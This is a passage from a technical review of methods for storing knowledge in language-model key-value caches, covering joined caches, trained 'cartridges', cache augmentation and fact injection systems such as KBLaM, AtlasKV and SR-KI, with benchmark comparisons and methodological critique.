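Suppose one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. If the model processes them together, tokens in the second passage can attend to the first, so the second passage's keys and values can encode that this person directed the film. If the model processes them separately, neither cache contains that link, and the model has to connect the two facts when it processes the question.

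Pustovit tested joined caches on 200 HotpotQA questions with Qwen3-8B. Processing all the text in one pass gave 84.0% accuracy. Joining two separately computed caches, both starting at position 0, gave 78.0%. Computing the second cache with the first already loaded gave 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the loss to the wrong positions. But building the caches in sequence both corrects the positions and lets tokens in the second passage attend to the first, so the test doesn't show which change mattered. The second cache also then depends on the first, so the system can't reuse it after a different passage.

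Shi and colleagues tested correcting only the positions. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches answering without the documents and 1 matches recomputing the whole prompt. Across five models, correcting only the positions scored an average of 0.63 on questions about scientific papers, 0.55 on other single documents and 0.21 on HotpotQA. With Qwen3-8B, the model Pustovit used, it scored only 0.03 on HotpotQA. Shi and colleagues used full Wikipedia articles and often many more than two blocks, which may be why they found a much larger loss than Pustovit did.

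Wrong positions can still make results much worse. In another of their tests, one copy of the model wrote a note and a second copy answered questions from the note's cache. The second copy did worse with the cache in its old positions than with no documents, but correcting the positions brought scores close to those from full recomputation. So fixing the positions may be enough for a single moved cache, but when a question depends on several caches, the missing links between them matter more than the positions.

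Recomputing a few tokens restores some of those links. LegoLink, which recomputes the first two tokens of each block, raised the average HotpotQA score from 0.21 to 0.46. Arslan had tried a scattered recomputation under the same name and found an error of 5.7 nats, far worse than with no recomputation. Arslan concluded that scattered recomputation can't repair a moved cache with little compute in any model. But Shi and colleagues found that LegoLink beat position correction on four of their five models, so Arslan's result is more likely specific to that implementation.

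### Having a memory and using it

*EASE-KV* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on missing links. A model might fail to use a memory in its cache because the cache lacks the connection that the question needs, or because the cache contains the connection but receives too little attention. The paper tests each explanation separately, keeping the facts and the model fixed.

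To test the effect of missing connections between facts, they computed two caches from the same tokens at the same positions. One used the normal causal mask, and the other also blocked attention between facts. Allowing attention between facts raised accuracy from 54.5% to 79.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 64% to 74% on a Llama model and from 69% to 79% on a Gemma model. Missing facts or different positions can't explain the gain, because both caches held every required fact at the same positions.

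They also compared caching a conversation one turn at a time with caching a whole session together. Separate turns gave 11.2% accuracy and whole sessions gave 32.0%, about the same as the 31.2% from putting the text in the prompt. They then added cues when loading the separate turns to help the model connect them, but none recovered the lost accuracy. Separators gave 10.4%, numbered anchors 9.6% and semantic anchors 11.2%. Such cues leave the stored keys and values unchanged. Caching whole sessions avoids the loss, but the system must then load an entire session to use one turn.

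To test for too little attention, they left the cache as it was and added a bias to the attention scores of each memory's tokens. Memories with the evidence received +2 and the rest −2, which multiplies the odds of attending to evidence over a distractor by exp(4), or about 55. On 200 questions, the results were:

| Condition | All questions | One fact needed | Several facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
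| Memories as text | 74.5% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Memories as a cache | 44.5% | 51.0% | 25.5% |
| Cache with bias | 75.0% | 83.9% | 49.0% |

The bias helped greatly, so the cache held useful information that the model had not been using. It still left a gap of almost 16 points on questions that need several facts, as expected if some connections were never stored, though there were only 51 such questions. The bias is also impractical because it requires knowing in advance which memories hold the answer, and the text condition had no such help. Boosting only the memory most similar to the question lowered overall accuracy to 30.0%. On LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations, the evidence bias raised accuracy from 31.2% to 38.4%, still well below the 51.6% from text.

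InferScale tries to store the connections in advance. It computes each fact's cache after a number of preceding conversation turns, then keeps only the fact's own keys and values. Li and Pandey prove that this is exact only if the same tokens come before the fact when the system uses it, which rarely happens. With 50 retrieved facts, accuracy on LoCoMo was:

| Model | Facts cached alone | Cached after 50 turns | Facts as text (Mem0) |
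|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 58.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 69.4% | 79.1% |

Li and Pandey describe the accuracy as nearly that of prompting, which is fair for Llama, but the largest model loses almost ten points. The gap depends on how much the system retrieves and on the type of question. With only five facts, Llama scored higher with facts cached alone (62.2%) than with text (57.0%). On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, Mistral scored 52.3% with the cache and 68.1% with text.

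Longer passages may need less help, since each contains more of its own context. On news questions that require several documents, Li and Pandey cached chunks of 1,024 tokens, each computed with the previous five chunks as context. Llama and Mistral did slightly better with the caches than with text, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49.2% with text to 42.6% with the caches.

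## Can a document be trained into a short artificial cache?

A stored cache is as long as the text it came from, so a 100,000-token document takes 12.2 GiB with Llama-3.1-8B. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cache with a much shorter one whose keys and values are trained. On some benchmarks, a trained cache a tenth or even a hundredth as long works as well as the full text. It does much worse on questions that need exact figures from tables, and separately trained caches interfere with each other when a system loads many at once.

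### Self-study

Eyuboglu and colleagues call the trained cache a cartridge. It is a set of p key-value pairs at every layer, like the prefix in prefix-tuning. With p = 2,048, it takes up 256 MiB in Llama-3.1-8B. Training starts from the cache that the model computes for the document's first p tokens, then adjusts the keys and values while the model stays frozen. The first position also stays fixed, because many heads use it as an attention sink. In some runs that trained it too, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dipped below 30%.

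The simplest training task is to predict the document's own text. This produced a cache that could recite the document almost perfectly and used 107 times less memory than the full one, but it did poorly on other kinds of question. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore have the model write its own training material, in a procedure they call self-study:

1. The system picks a random chunk of the document, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long.
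2. One copy of the model reads the chunk and writes a question or request about it. A generic instruction tells it what to write, such as a factual question, a request for a summary or a practical task.
3. A second copy, which also has the chunk, answers.
4. Training adjusts the cartridge until the model predicts this conversation in the same way with the cartridge as it does with the chunk.

The last step minimises

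Σ₍ₓ,c₎ Σᵢ KL( P(· | c, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_Z(· | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

over the cartridge Z. Here c is a chunk, x is a conversation about it, P gives the frozen model's next-token probabilities with the chunk in its context, and P_Z gives them with the cartridge instead. The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)), measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the chunk leads the model to give "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.9 and "aspirin" 0.1, while the cartridge gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only if the two sets are identical.

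Both the training loss and the variety of instructions affect how well the cache works. In the MTOB benchmark, the model uses a grammar book to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers. Training the cache by matching probabilities instead of predicting the conversations' text raised the score by more than 8 points of chrF, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0.

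### Comparison with full text and with LoRA

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, cartridges matched the full text using as little as a tenth of the memory on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, they needed as little as a hundredth, though that test measured how well the model predicted reference answers, not whether its own answers were correct. Averaged over the benchmarks, cartridges reduced memory use 38.6-fold and let a GPU serving many users generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Self-study also works on documents that don't fit in the context window. A cartridge trained on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook did as well as a 60,000-token version shortened by hand.

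Other ways of shrinking the prompt or the cache lost quality even at half the original size. But DuoAttention, the cache-compression method in this comparison, may be a weak baseline. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) found that DuoAttention performed poorly when it kept a fifth of the cache or less, and left it out of its own main comparison.

The full text was also a fairly easy baseline to match, because models often use very long contexts badly. In a later test, Qwen3-8B answered 87.4% of LongHealth questions correctly when given only the relevant patient's record as text, but 65.5% when given ten patients' records. A cartridge a tenth as long as the relevant record scored 80.1%. So a cartridge can match or beat a long prompt full of irrelevant text and still do worse than a short prompt with only the relevant text.

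Self-study can train a LoRA update to the weights instead of a cache. On LongHealth, the best cartridge scored 55.6% and the best LoRA update 47.3%. On MMLU, whose questions are unrelated to the documents, a LoRA update of about 1 GB scored 45.3% and a cartridge of similar size 54.3%. Eyuboglu and colleagues don't know why the cartridge does so much less damage. They report that LoRA's MMLU score fell from 60.0%, though, and if that is the unmodified model's score, even their smallest cartridge lowered it by about five points.

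Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that cartridges disturb answers to unrelated questions more than the full document does. Some of these answers cited the document as their source. They attribute this to the loss, which covers only conversations about the document, so nothing in training keeps the injected mass low on unrelated questions. One of their two remedies adds general questions to the training data and uses the model's answers without a cartridge as targets. The other trains a small classifier to decide whether to load the cartridge. On four benchmarks, both restored general abilities while keeping the cartridge's advantage on questions about the document.

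### What the keys and values learn

In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) compared cartridges at successive points in training and found that the values often rotated about ten times as much as the keys. Diaz proposes that the keys act as routers, directing queries to positions whose values hold the document's content.

If so, cartridges for different documents should be able to exchange keys. Diaz trained one cartridge on LongHealth and another on unrelated material (a company's annual report for the Llama models, a research paper for Qwen), then combined the second one's keys with the first one's values. On 200 LongHealth questions with five options each, the number of correct answers was:

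| Model | Original keys | Swapped keys | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 |

Accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7 percentage points, and the swapped versions still beat the model with no cartridge. Diaz calls the loss mild, but the last column shows that the swap changed many individual answers even where total accuracy barely moved. On the largest model, the swapped version correctly answered only 34 of the 76 questions that the original had got right, compared with the 26 expected by chance if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

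The two cartridges also started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients, and trained for only a fraction of the usual time. Their keys had probably changed little, so the swap exchanged two similar sets. The result supports the idea that training stores information mostly in the values, and that one set of starting keys can serve different documents. It does not show that keys from cartridges with different starting texts are interchangeable. Training with frozen keys, which Diaz suggests but did not try, would be a more direct test.

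The routing account does fit Eyuboglu and colleagues' results for different starting points. On LongHealth, a cartridge reached 29.9% when it started from random vectors, 51.3% from the cache of unrelated text, and 55.3% from the document's opening. The unrelated text contained none of the answers, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than the document's content. Keys computed from real text already match different queries to different positions, whereas with random keys the routing and the content have to be learned together. In ten runs on a small Llama model, Diaz found that training was faster when it started from short chunks sampled throughout the document than when it started from the opening.

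### Loading several cartridges at once

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate cartridges on four companies' annual reports and joined them in pairs. On questions that needed both reports, the model predicted the reference answers better with a pair than with either cartridge alone. It also did better with a pair than with the reports' text in its context, but the two reports together exceeded the context window, so part of the text had to be left out.

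The approach breaks down with more cartridges. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one for each of 20 LongHealth patients, at a twentieth of each record's length, and tested them with Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Only the right patient's cartridge | All 20 cartridges |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, up to 10 at a time | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Together, up to 20 at a time | 79.0% | 77.8% |

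The model scored 37.5% with no record, so loading all 20 separately trained cartridges was worse than loading none. A cartridge trained alone never shares a softmax with other cartridges, so it isn't trained to leave attention for them. Hardalov and colleagues therefore load other patients' cartridges alongside the right one in a quarter of the training examples, and keep the loss unchanged. The improvement in the first column suggests that this training also makes each cartridge better when used alone.

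Each 1,000 positions take about 551 MiB during training, so hundreds of cartridges can't fit on one GPU at once. The system keeps 20 on the GPU and replaces half of them every ten steps, favoring replacements with the least training so far. It also initializes each cartridge from its own document and has a larger model write the practice questions.

Separate cartridges also worked better than a single large one. One cartridge of 28,672 positions, trained on all 20 patients, scored 72.6%, while the 20 jointly trained cartridges scored 77.8% with fewer than 12,000 positions in total. For larger collections, a search step can choose which cartridges to load. On LongHealth, this matched the model's 75.4% score with retrieved text and used 2,673 positions instead of 9,860.

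In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) found that duplicate start-of-text markers also cause interference. Joining eight separately trained cartridges on Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Each cartridge carried its own marker, while a normal context has only one. Removing the extra seven recovered 13.8 points, just over half of the loss. Hardalov and colleagues left special tokens in place, so duplicates may also explain part of the collapse they observed.

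Shepard also drew 30% of each cartridge's practice conversations from other patients' records, but joining eight of these cartridges still lowered the score by 22.5 points. The added conversations may have helped so little because they expose a cartridge to other patients' text but apparently not to other cartridges competing for attention.

### Which questions lose most

Hardalov and colleagues also measured how accuracy falls as cartridges get shorter, on five benchmarks and always with the right document's cartridge loaded. The last column gives the share of the full text's benefit over no document that remains at a hundredth of the length:

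| Benchmark | No document | Full text | 1/5 length | 1/20 length | 1/100 length | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechQA (technical support) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 100% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 90% |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 84% |
| LongHealth (patient records) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 80% |
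| FinQA (financial tables) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 45.0 | 23.0 | 31% |

FinQA loses by far the most. Its questions require calculations with figures from company reports, so a single wrong number makes the answer wrong, and any of the many numbers in a table might be needed. Document length doesn't explain the difference. FinQA and TechQA documents are both short, and their smallest cartridges average 17 and 19 positions, yet TechQA loses nothing. TechQA's answers are solutions to software problems, and a short cartridge can apparently keep the gist of a solution more easily than a table of unrelated figures.

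Some of the loss on FinQA comes from the practice questions, which in the original self-study procedure were mostly about the prose and neglected the tables. With ten FinQA documents and a 512-position cartridge for each, those questions gave 55.9%. Questions from a larger model, with more of them about the longer documents, gave 64.7%, close to the 66.8% from text. But a cartridge this long is about half the length of a typical FinQA document, and better questions may not help as much at higher compression.

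### Training cost and reuse

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs to train a good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. By a rough calculation, one H100 can process a 100,000-token document in about ten seconds, so training takes as much GPU time as processing the document more than a thousand times. Storing the exact cache also avoids reprocessing the document, and creating it takes only one pass. The cartridge's advantage is its smaller size, which lets one GPU serve more users and generate faster. Cartridges therefore best suit documents that many people query over a long period.

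The document should also change rarely. Shepard updated cartridges by continuing their training as new records arrived. Training only on the new material took a fifteenth of the compute needed to include all the old material, but after thirteen updates the cartridge was no better than one that had never been updated. Including half of the old material worked about as well as including all of it, and took roughly half the compute of starting again.

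Part of a cartridge's score also comes from its starting point, which takes almost no computation to produce. On LongHealth, Shepard's model scored 41.5% without the record, 48.7% with an untrained cartridge and 59.2% with a trained one, so about two-fifths of the improvement came from caching the opening of the record. Out of 1,000 answers, training corrected 195 but made 90 correct ones wrong.

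Methods that need less compute derive a short cache from the full one. Attention matching keeps some of the original keys, then fits new values and attention biases so that the short cache behaves like the full one. Laguna and colleagues found that attention matching changes answers to unrelated questions less than a cartridge does, but also preserves less of the document.

Simple averaging takes even less computation. *InduceKV* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help a frozen image-and-text model learn a series of tasks. The system divides each stored example into eight segments, averages the keys and values within each, and keeps at most 256 examples. It scales each example's keys and values by the example's similarity to the current input, and a gate at each layer scales the values again. On two benchmarks, it beat the best competing method by 0.9 and 1.4 points on average.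 A poorly matched example still receives some attention, because shrinking its keys towards zero brings their scores towards zero rather than minus infinity.

### Adding computation instead of a document

A trained network can also extend a cache without adding any outside information. Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, attach a second network, which they call a coprocessor, to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The coprocessor starts as a copy of Gemma. It reads the cache of the prompt x together with some trained placeholder vectors, and in one pass produces a set of new vectors z. During training these enter the frozen model as if they were embedded tokens, so the model computes their keys and values itself. Only the coprocessor and the placeholders change, and they do so to maximise

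E[ log P(y | x, z) ]

where y is the text that follows. In most experiments y was the next 16 tokens of ordinary training text, so the coprocessor learned to supply whatever would help the model predict what comes next. A cartridge needs new training for each document, whereas one coprocessor serves every prompt.

Adding 64 vectors raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 21.4% to 31.4%, and on MMLU from 52.0% to 56.7%. Gains on other tests were often smaller, such as 2.1 points on harder mathematics problems and 0.4 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. More vectors generally helped. With 32 added vectors, GSM8K accuracy was 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for 32 trained vectors that stay the same for every prompt and 23.2% for asking the model to think step by step.

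These comparisons show that fixed vectors are not enough, but they don't separate the benefit of writing into the cache from that of adding a second network as large as the first. The coprocessor was trained on roughly 200 billion tokens, and Liu and colleagues do not report how Gemma itself would have performed after the same training. How much of the coprocessor is trained clearly matters, since GSM8K accuracy with 32 vectors was at most 24.0% when only a LoRA update to it was trained.

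## Can a single fact be encoded directly as a key and a value?

A cartridge has to be trained for each document, but *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) trains a converter once and then uses it to turn any new fact into one key-value pair per layer. The frozen model can find a fact among hundreds of these pairs and roughly restate it. It finds the right fact less often as the number of pairs grows, and it often loses the exact wording. There is little evidence so far that it can chain several facts together.

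### From a triple to a pair

KBLaM stores knowledge as triples of a name, a property and a value. One of the paper's examples is (Samosa Sage, purpose, to provoke thought and discussion), where Samosa Sage is an invented philosopher. A sentence encoder, which is a separate network that turns text into a vector of fixed length, reads "The purpose of Samosa Sage" and "To provoke thought and discussion" separately and returns 1,536 numbers for each. At every layer l of Llama 3 8B, two trained matrices convert the first vector into a key and the second into a value:

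kₗ = Aₗ f("The purpose of Samosa Sage")

uₗ = Bₗ f("To provoke thought and discussion")

When someone asks "What is the purpose of Samosa Sage?", the model computes two queries for each token of the question in each layer. It compares the usual query with the other tokens, and a second query, produced by an extra trained matrix, with the facts. It then applies one softmax to all the scores. If training has worked, the tokens of the name match this fact's key much better than any other, so the layer's output moves towards the fact's value, and later layers turn that into words.

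The facts have keys and values but no queries, so they can't attend to each other or the question. Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention because the table of attention scores has N columns, one for each prompt token, and M + N rows, one for each of the M facts and each prompt token. The order of the facts makes no difference. When a fact changes, only that fact has to be encoded again, whereas changing a sentence in an ordinary cache alters the keys and values of everything after it.

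With KBLaM, the attention work grows with (M + N) × N, where M is the number of facts and N is the number of tokens in the question. For 10,000 facts and a 30-token question, that is about 300,000 scores per head and layer. If each fact took 20 tokens as text, prefill would need about 20 billion. Storing the text's keys and values in a cache would provide most of that reduction, since the question would then need about 6 million scores, or 20 times as many as with KBLaM. KBLaM's encoding also shortens the cache by a factor equal to the number of tokens per fact, and allows facts to be replaced one at a time.

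Training adjusts the conversion matrices and the extra query matrices while Llama's own weights stay fixed. The query matrices alone hold about 537 million numbers (32 layers of 4,096 × 4,096). GPT wrote the training facts, about 135,000 triples giving a description, objectives and a purpose for each of 45,000 invented names. It was instructed to make the facts unrelated to the names so that Llama could not guess the answers. Each training example combined a question with 10 to 100 triples, and training took one or two days on a single GPU.

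### Finding a fact and answering from it

To test whether KBLaM attends to the right fact, Wang and colleagues averaged its attention weights over all heads at layer 15 and ranked the facts by the result. On synthetic facts held out of training, KBLaM ranked the right fact in the top five about as often as BM25, a standard keyword search, but BM25 ranked it first slightly more often. When they reworded the names in the questions, changing "Euler's Edifice" to "Euler's Building", for example, KBLaM beat BM25 at every knowledge base size. On facts drawn from the emails of the energy company Enron, both methods did worse, and KBLaM's accuracy fell more.

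Answer quality followed the same pattern. On synthetic facts, the answers were about as good as when the model had the triples as text, though memory limited this comparison to 200 triples. On Enron, they were worse, but still better than with no facts.

KBLaM also learns to refuse a question when no fact answers it. In tests where 20 of 100 questions had no answer among the facts, the share of those 20 that it refused stayed the same as the collection grew. It also began to refuse answerable questions, but these wrong refusals increased more slowly than when the model had the triples in its prompt.

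Facts about invented names never contradict what the model has already learned. *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests contradictions with whole passages, which the frozen model reads through a separate attention branch. On science questions with passages altered to support a wrong answer, Qwen3-14B followed the passage 83.5% of the time through the branch and 19.1% of the time when the passage was in the prompt. This comparison favours the branch, because the branch was trained to follow such passages and the prompt version was cut to 64 tokens. Without that training, the model almost never followed passages read through the branch, so a separate branch does not by itself make the model accept the information it carries. On altered medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the prompt more often than the branch (45.4% against 27.6%).

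### Larger collections

Because many pairs dilute attention, KBLaM lowers every fact's score by the same amount once there are more than 100 facts. With M facts, it adds ln(100/M) to each score, or −4.6 for 10,000 facts. This keeps the facts' combined share of attention roughly where it was in training, so they don't draw too much attention away from the prompt. But the shift can't help the right fact stand out, because it applies equally to all of them. Suppose the right fact scores 6 and the rest score 0. With or without the shift, the right fact gets 80% of the attention that goes to facts when there are 100 of them, and 4% when there are 10,000.

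*AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with more varied training facts and a search that discards most facts before the softmax. KBLaM's training facts covered only three properties. AtlasKV takes 20,000 triples from a large knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, and rewrites each relation as a noun. If the graph records that John founded StockLemon.com because he had made profits, the key becomes "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com" and the value is the part about profits.

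The search groups similar keys into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, with an averaged key for each group. For a billion facts, there are 1,000 top-level keys. The model scores those and keeps the best 128, which cover 128,000 middle-level keys. It scores these too, keeps the best 64, then scores the 64,000 facts beneath them and includes the best 16 in the attention. In total it scores 193,000 keys instead of a billion.

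With this search, a billion facts need less than 20 GB of GPU memory, while KBLaM needs over 40 GB for 100,000. The rest of the graph still has to be stored outside GPU memory, and even with the smaller of the paper's two encoders, a billion pairs of vectors take about 1.5 terabytes at 16-bit precision. The search also moves keys between ordinary memory and the GPU. With 10,000 facts, this raised the average time per question from 2.1 to 6.2 seconds.

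The billion-fact result concerns memory only. The accuracy tables stop at 10,000 facts. This one shows how often the right fact received the most attention at layer 15, on a graph built from web text and on Enron:

| Test set | Facts | KBLaM | AtlasKV with search | AtlasKV, all facts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web graph | 100 | 23.6% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| Web graph | 10,000 | 3.6% | 40.0% | 61.8% |
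| Enron | 100 | 50.9% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| Enron | 10,000 | 7.3% | 21.8% | 27.3% |

Each percentage appears to come from about 55 questions. The gains are largest on the web graph, whose questions Huang and colleagues built the same way as their training data. On Enron, with a larger encoder and 10,000 facts, AtlasKV with the search did no better than KBLaM (19.0% against 20.7%). The answers are also worse with 10,000 facts. GPT-4o gave them average scores of 46 and 51 out of 100 on two graphs, while answers from text, tested with far fewer facts, scored over 90.

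Huang and colleagues also trained a version in which they paired keys with random values. Up to a certain step, its training loss was the same as with the correct pairs. After that, the loss with correct pairs dropped sharply, while the loss with random pairs kept falling slowly. Early in training, then, the added matrices improve the answers without using the facts, so a falling loss alone would not show that the model had learned to look anything up.

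### Training attention to choose

KBLaM and AtlasKV never tell the model which fact to attend to. They reward only the right answer and leave attention to work itself out. Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, add a direct penalty for attending to the wrong facts at one chosen layer:

loss = −(1/J) Σⱼ ln( exp(aⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/T) )

Here aⱼ is the score of a correct entry, averaged over the tokens of the question, and J is the number of correct entries. The sum in the denominator covers that entry and the wrong entries with the highest scores. Dividing by T, which is 0.05, multiplies differences between scores by 20, so even a small lead for the correct entry lowers the loss. When the model answers, the chosen layer selects 100 entries, and all later layers use only those.

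The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and facts in Chinese from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has a second entry that gives it a random capital letter as a label, which the model must state along with its answer, so a collection of 40,000 entries seems to hold about 20,000 facts. The first two result columns give the share of correct labels. The last two show how often all the entries needed for a question ranked highest, first when only the sentence encoder was used to compare the question with the keys, then when SR-KI's attention was used.

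| Entries | Labels, KBLaM | Labels, SR-KI | Ranking, encoder alone | Ranking, SR-KI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.3% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 78.0% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 69.4% | 71.1% | 80.3% |

SR-KI clearly performs better than KBLaM with large collections. But KBLaM's 0.9% is below the 4% expected from guessing letters, so the model had probably stopped producing normal answers. Yu and colleagues leave the score shift out of their equations for KBLaM. If they also left it out of their tests, the facts would have drawn too much attention away from the question, and the comparison would exaggerate KBLaM's weakness.

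The encoder columns suggest that most of the ability to find facts comes from the sentence encoder, which places a question near the right key before anyone trains the language model's attention. SR-KI improves little on the encoder up to 10,000 entries. At 40,000, most of SR-KI's advantage comes from questions about two different entities, where it ranked all the entries correctly 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the encoder alone.

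The penalty also made the model worse at refusing questions that no fact could answer. Both SR-KI and KBLaM refused less reliably as the collection grew.

### Which layers do the looking up?

Wang and colleagues saw attention single out the right fact most clearly at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, about halfway up. Yu and colleagues put the critical layer much higher in the same model, at layer 30. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, they found it at layer 32 of 36, 25 of 28 and 37 of 48.

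Wang and colleagues measured where attention pointed, whereas Yu and colleagues gave one layer at a time the correct facts and all the others wrong ones, then checked when the model still answered correctly. Attention at layer 15 could therefore identify a fact even if the model takes in most of its content at later layers. Layer 15 was also a poor guide to layer 25, the layer SR-KI chose. With 100 entries, KBLaM gave the right label 97.3% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, although the correct entries ranked in the top ten at layer 25 less than half the time. A model can evidently use a fact without ranking it highly at the layer being measured.

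The papers agree that the lowest layers do little retrieval. In KBLaM, the keys and values of different facts are nearly identical in those layers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the layers use them as a general instruction to consult the facts. When they injected facts at only every tenth layer, the model never refused a question. SR-KI did as well or better when the layers below its chosen one received random facts. Huang and colleagues found that injecting at every third layer gave better retrieval than injecting at every layer or every tenth.

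### Writing a word near the output

*Prometheus Mind* leaves almost nothing for the layers to work out. Outside code finds the answer to a question, and the system then adds one pair at layer 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B, while the model generates its first token. A small trained network produces the key. The value needs no training, because it comes from the model's own output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

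v = α × (row for the answer token / its length) × (length of the hidden state)

The hidden state is the token's vector in the residual stream, and α sets the strength. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with that token's row in the output matrix. Adding a multiple of the "chef" row to the final vector therefore raises the score of "chef" most directly. If each row had length 1 and the rows for "chef" and "cook" had a dot product of 0.3, adding 10 times the "chef" row would raise the two scores by 10 and 3, before the final rescaling. When the row is added at layer 35, only one more layer can disturb this effect. If it were added at a lower layer, many layers would process the vector first, and they were not trained to treat an output row as a word to predict.

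The paper doesn't explain how the vector reaches the residual stream intact. An ordinary value first passes through the attention layer's output projection, a learned matrix that would generally turn the row to point in a different direction. The row is also too large. It has 2,560 numbers, while the eight key-value heads in a layer of Qwen3-4B store 128 each, or 1,024 in all. The paper's formula gives the vector as many numbers as the hidden state, which would make sense if the code adds it after the projection. In that case, attention determines how much of the vector to add, but the vector is added directly to the residual stream.

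The paper reports four earlier attempts that failed:

- Averaging the embeddings of a fact's words and adding the result to the hidden states had no effect.
- A trained projection from facts to hidden states converged in training but did not change what the model generated.
- Replacing the hidden state near the top of the stack made the model repeat one word over and over.
- An injector trained together with the rest of the system answered every training fact correctly and no new ones.

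A separate test compared ways of making the value. A trained network got all 68 training facts right but none of 8 new ones, while using rows of the output matrix as values worked for 7 of the 8. The sample is tiny, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the network had to learn a suitable vector for each word from 68 examples, whereas the output matrix already contains one for every token. The output matrix method can therefore write any single token, but it would need an extension for names that take more than one, such as "New York".

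In the paper, blending a memory vector into the hidden state gave 91% accuracy at layer 30 and 62% at layer 35, where the model began to repeat itself. Key-value injection at layer 35 gave about 100%. The table includes results for key-value injection only at that depth, so it can't show that late injection is better than early injection. The successful version also differed in using output rows and writing only at the first token. The paper gives no sample size for any of these figures.

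The whole system answered 94.4% of 54 clean test cases correctly and 57.6% of all 132. It failed on every case with several subjects or several objects. Of 72 extraction errors, 64 came from misclassifying the relation, such as spouse or profession. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how well the adapters extract facts from conversation and provide little evidence about whether the injected key-value pair worked.

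### What one vector leaves out

KBLaM's answers can keep the topic of a fact but lose its details. One Enron fact gives the company Unocal's objective as to "secure OPIC funds for offshore oil and natural gas projects". OPIC was a US government agency that financed investment abroad. KBLaM answered that Unocal wanted to secure offshore oil and gas reserves, omitting both the agency and the funding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-length vector may not reproduce text word for word, and that this is a problem for names and numbers.

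SR-KI's tests give a rough idea of how large the loss is, because the answers are mostly short names. The model usually found the right fact but had trouble reproducing it. With 100 entries, the right ones ranked highest 98.4% of the time, but the model's answers scored 0.85 for similarity to the correct answers, where 1 means identical. When the facts were given as text, the score was 0.99.

In KBLaM, a fact's keys and values at all layers are linear functions of the same 3,072 numbers from the encoder, so adding the fact at more layers adds no new information about it. By comparison, an ordinary cached token in Llama 3 8B holds 65,536 numbers, which the model computes layer by layer.

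Splitting a fact into a key and a value also limits which questions can retrieve it. Only the key is used for matching, and the key for Samosa Sage contains the name and the property. A question that starts from the value, such as who wants to provoke thought and discussion, has no key to match. Cached text doesn't have this limit, since every word has its own key. AtlasKV can store a second pair for the reverse direction, which takes up another slot.

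### Lookup or reasoning?

KBLaM can elaborate on a fact it has retrieved. When asked how the invented company Tidal Surge aims to produce clean energy, it replied that the company harnesses tidal currents, which was not in the stored fact. It can also answer a question about two names, but it looks up each name separately. A question like "What does Alice's colleague do?" is harder when one stored fact is that Alice works with Bob and another is that Bob is a chef, because the model has to find Bob first and then use that result to find the second fact.

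Rectangular attention doesn't rule this out. One layer could read the value for Bob into the residual stream, and a higher layer could use it to compute a query that matches "the profession of Bob". SR-KI makes this harder because its later layers can attend only to the 100 entries that matched the original question, which doesn't mention Bob. If the design repeats the search for each new token, the model could instead write "Bob" as part of its answer and search again from there. Huang and colleagues think this helps to some extent, but that storing a graph as separate facts still blocks reasoning over several steps. KBLaM and SR-KI both leave such questions to future work.

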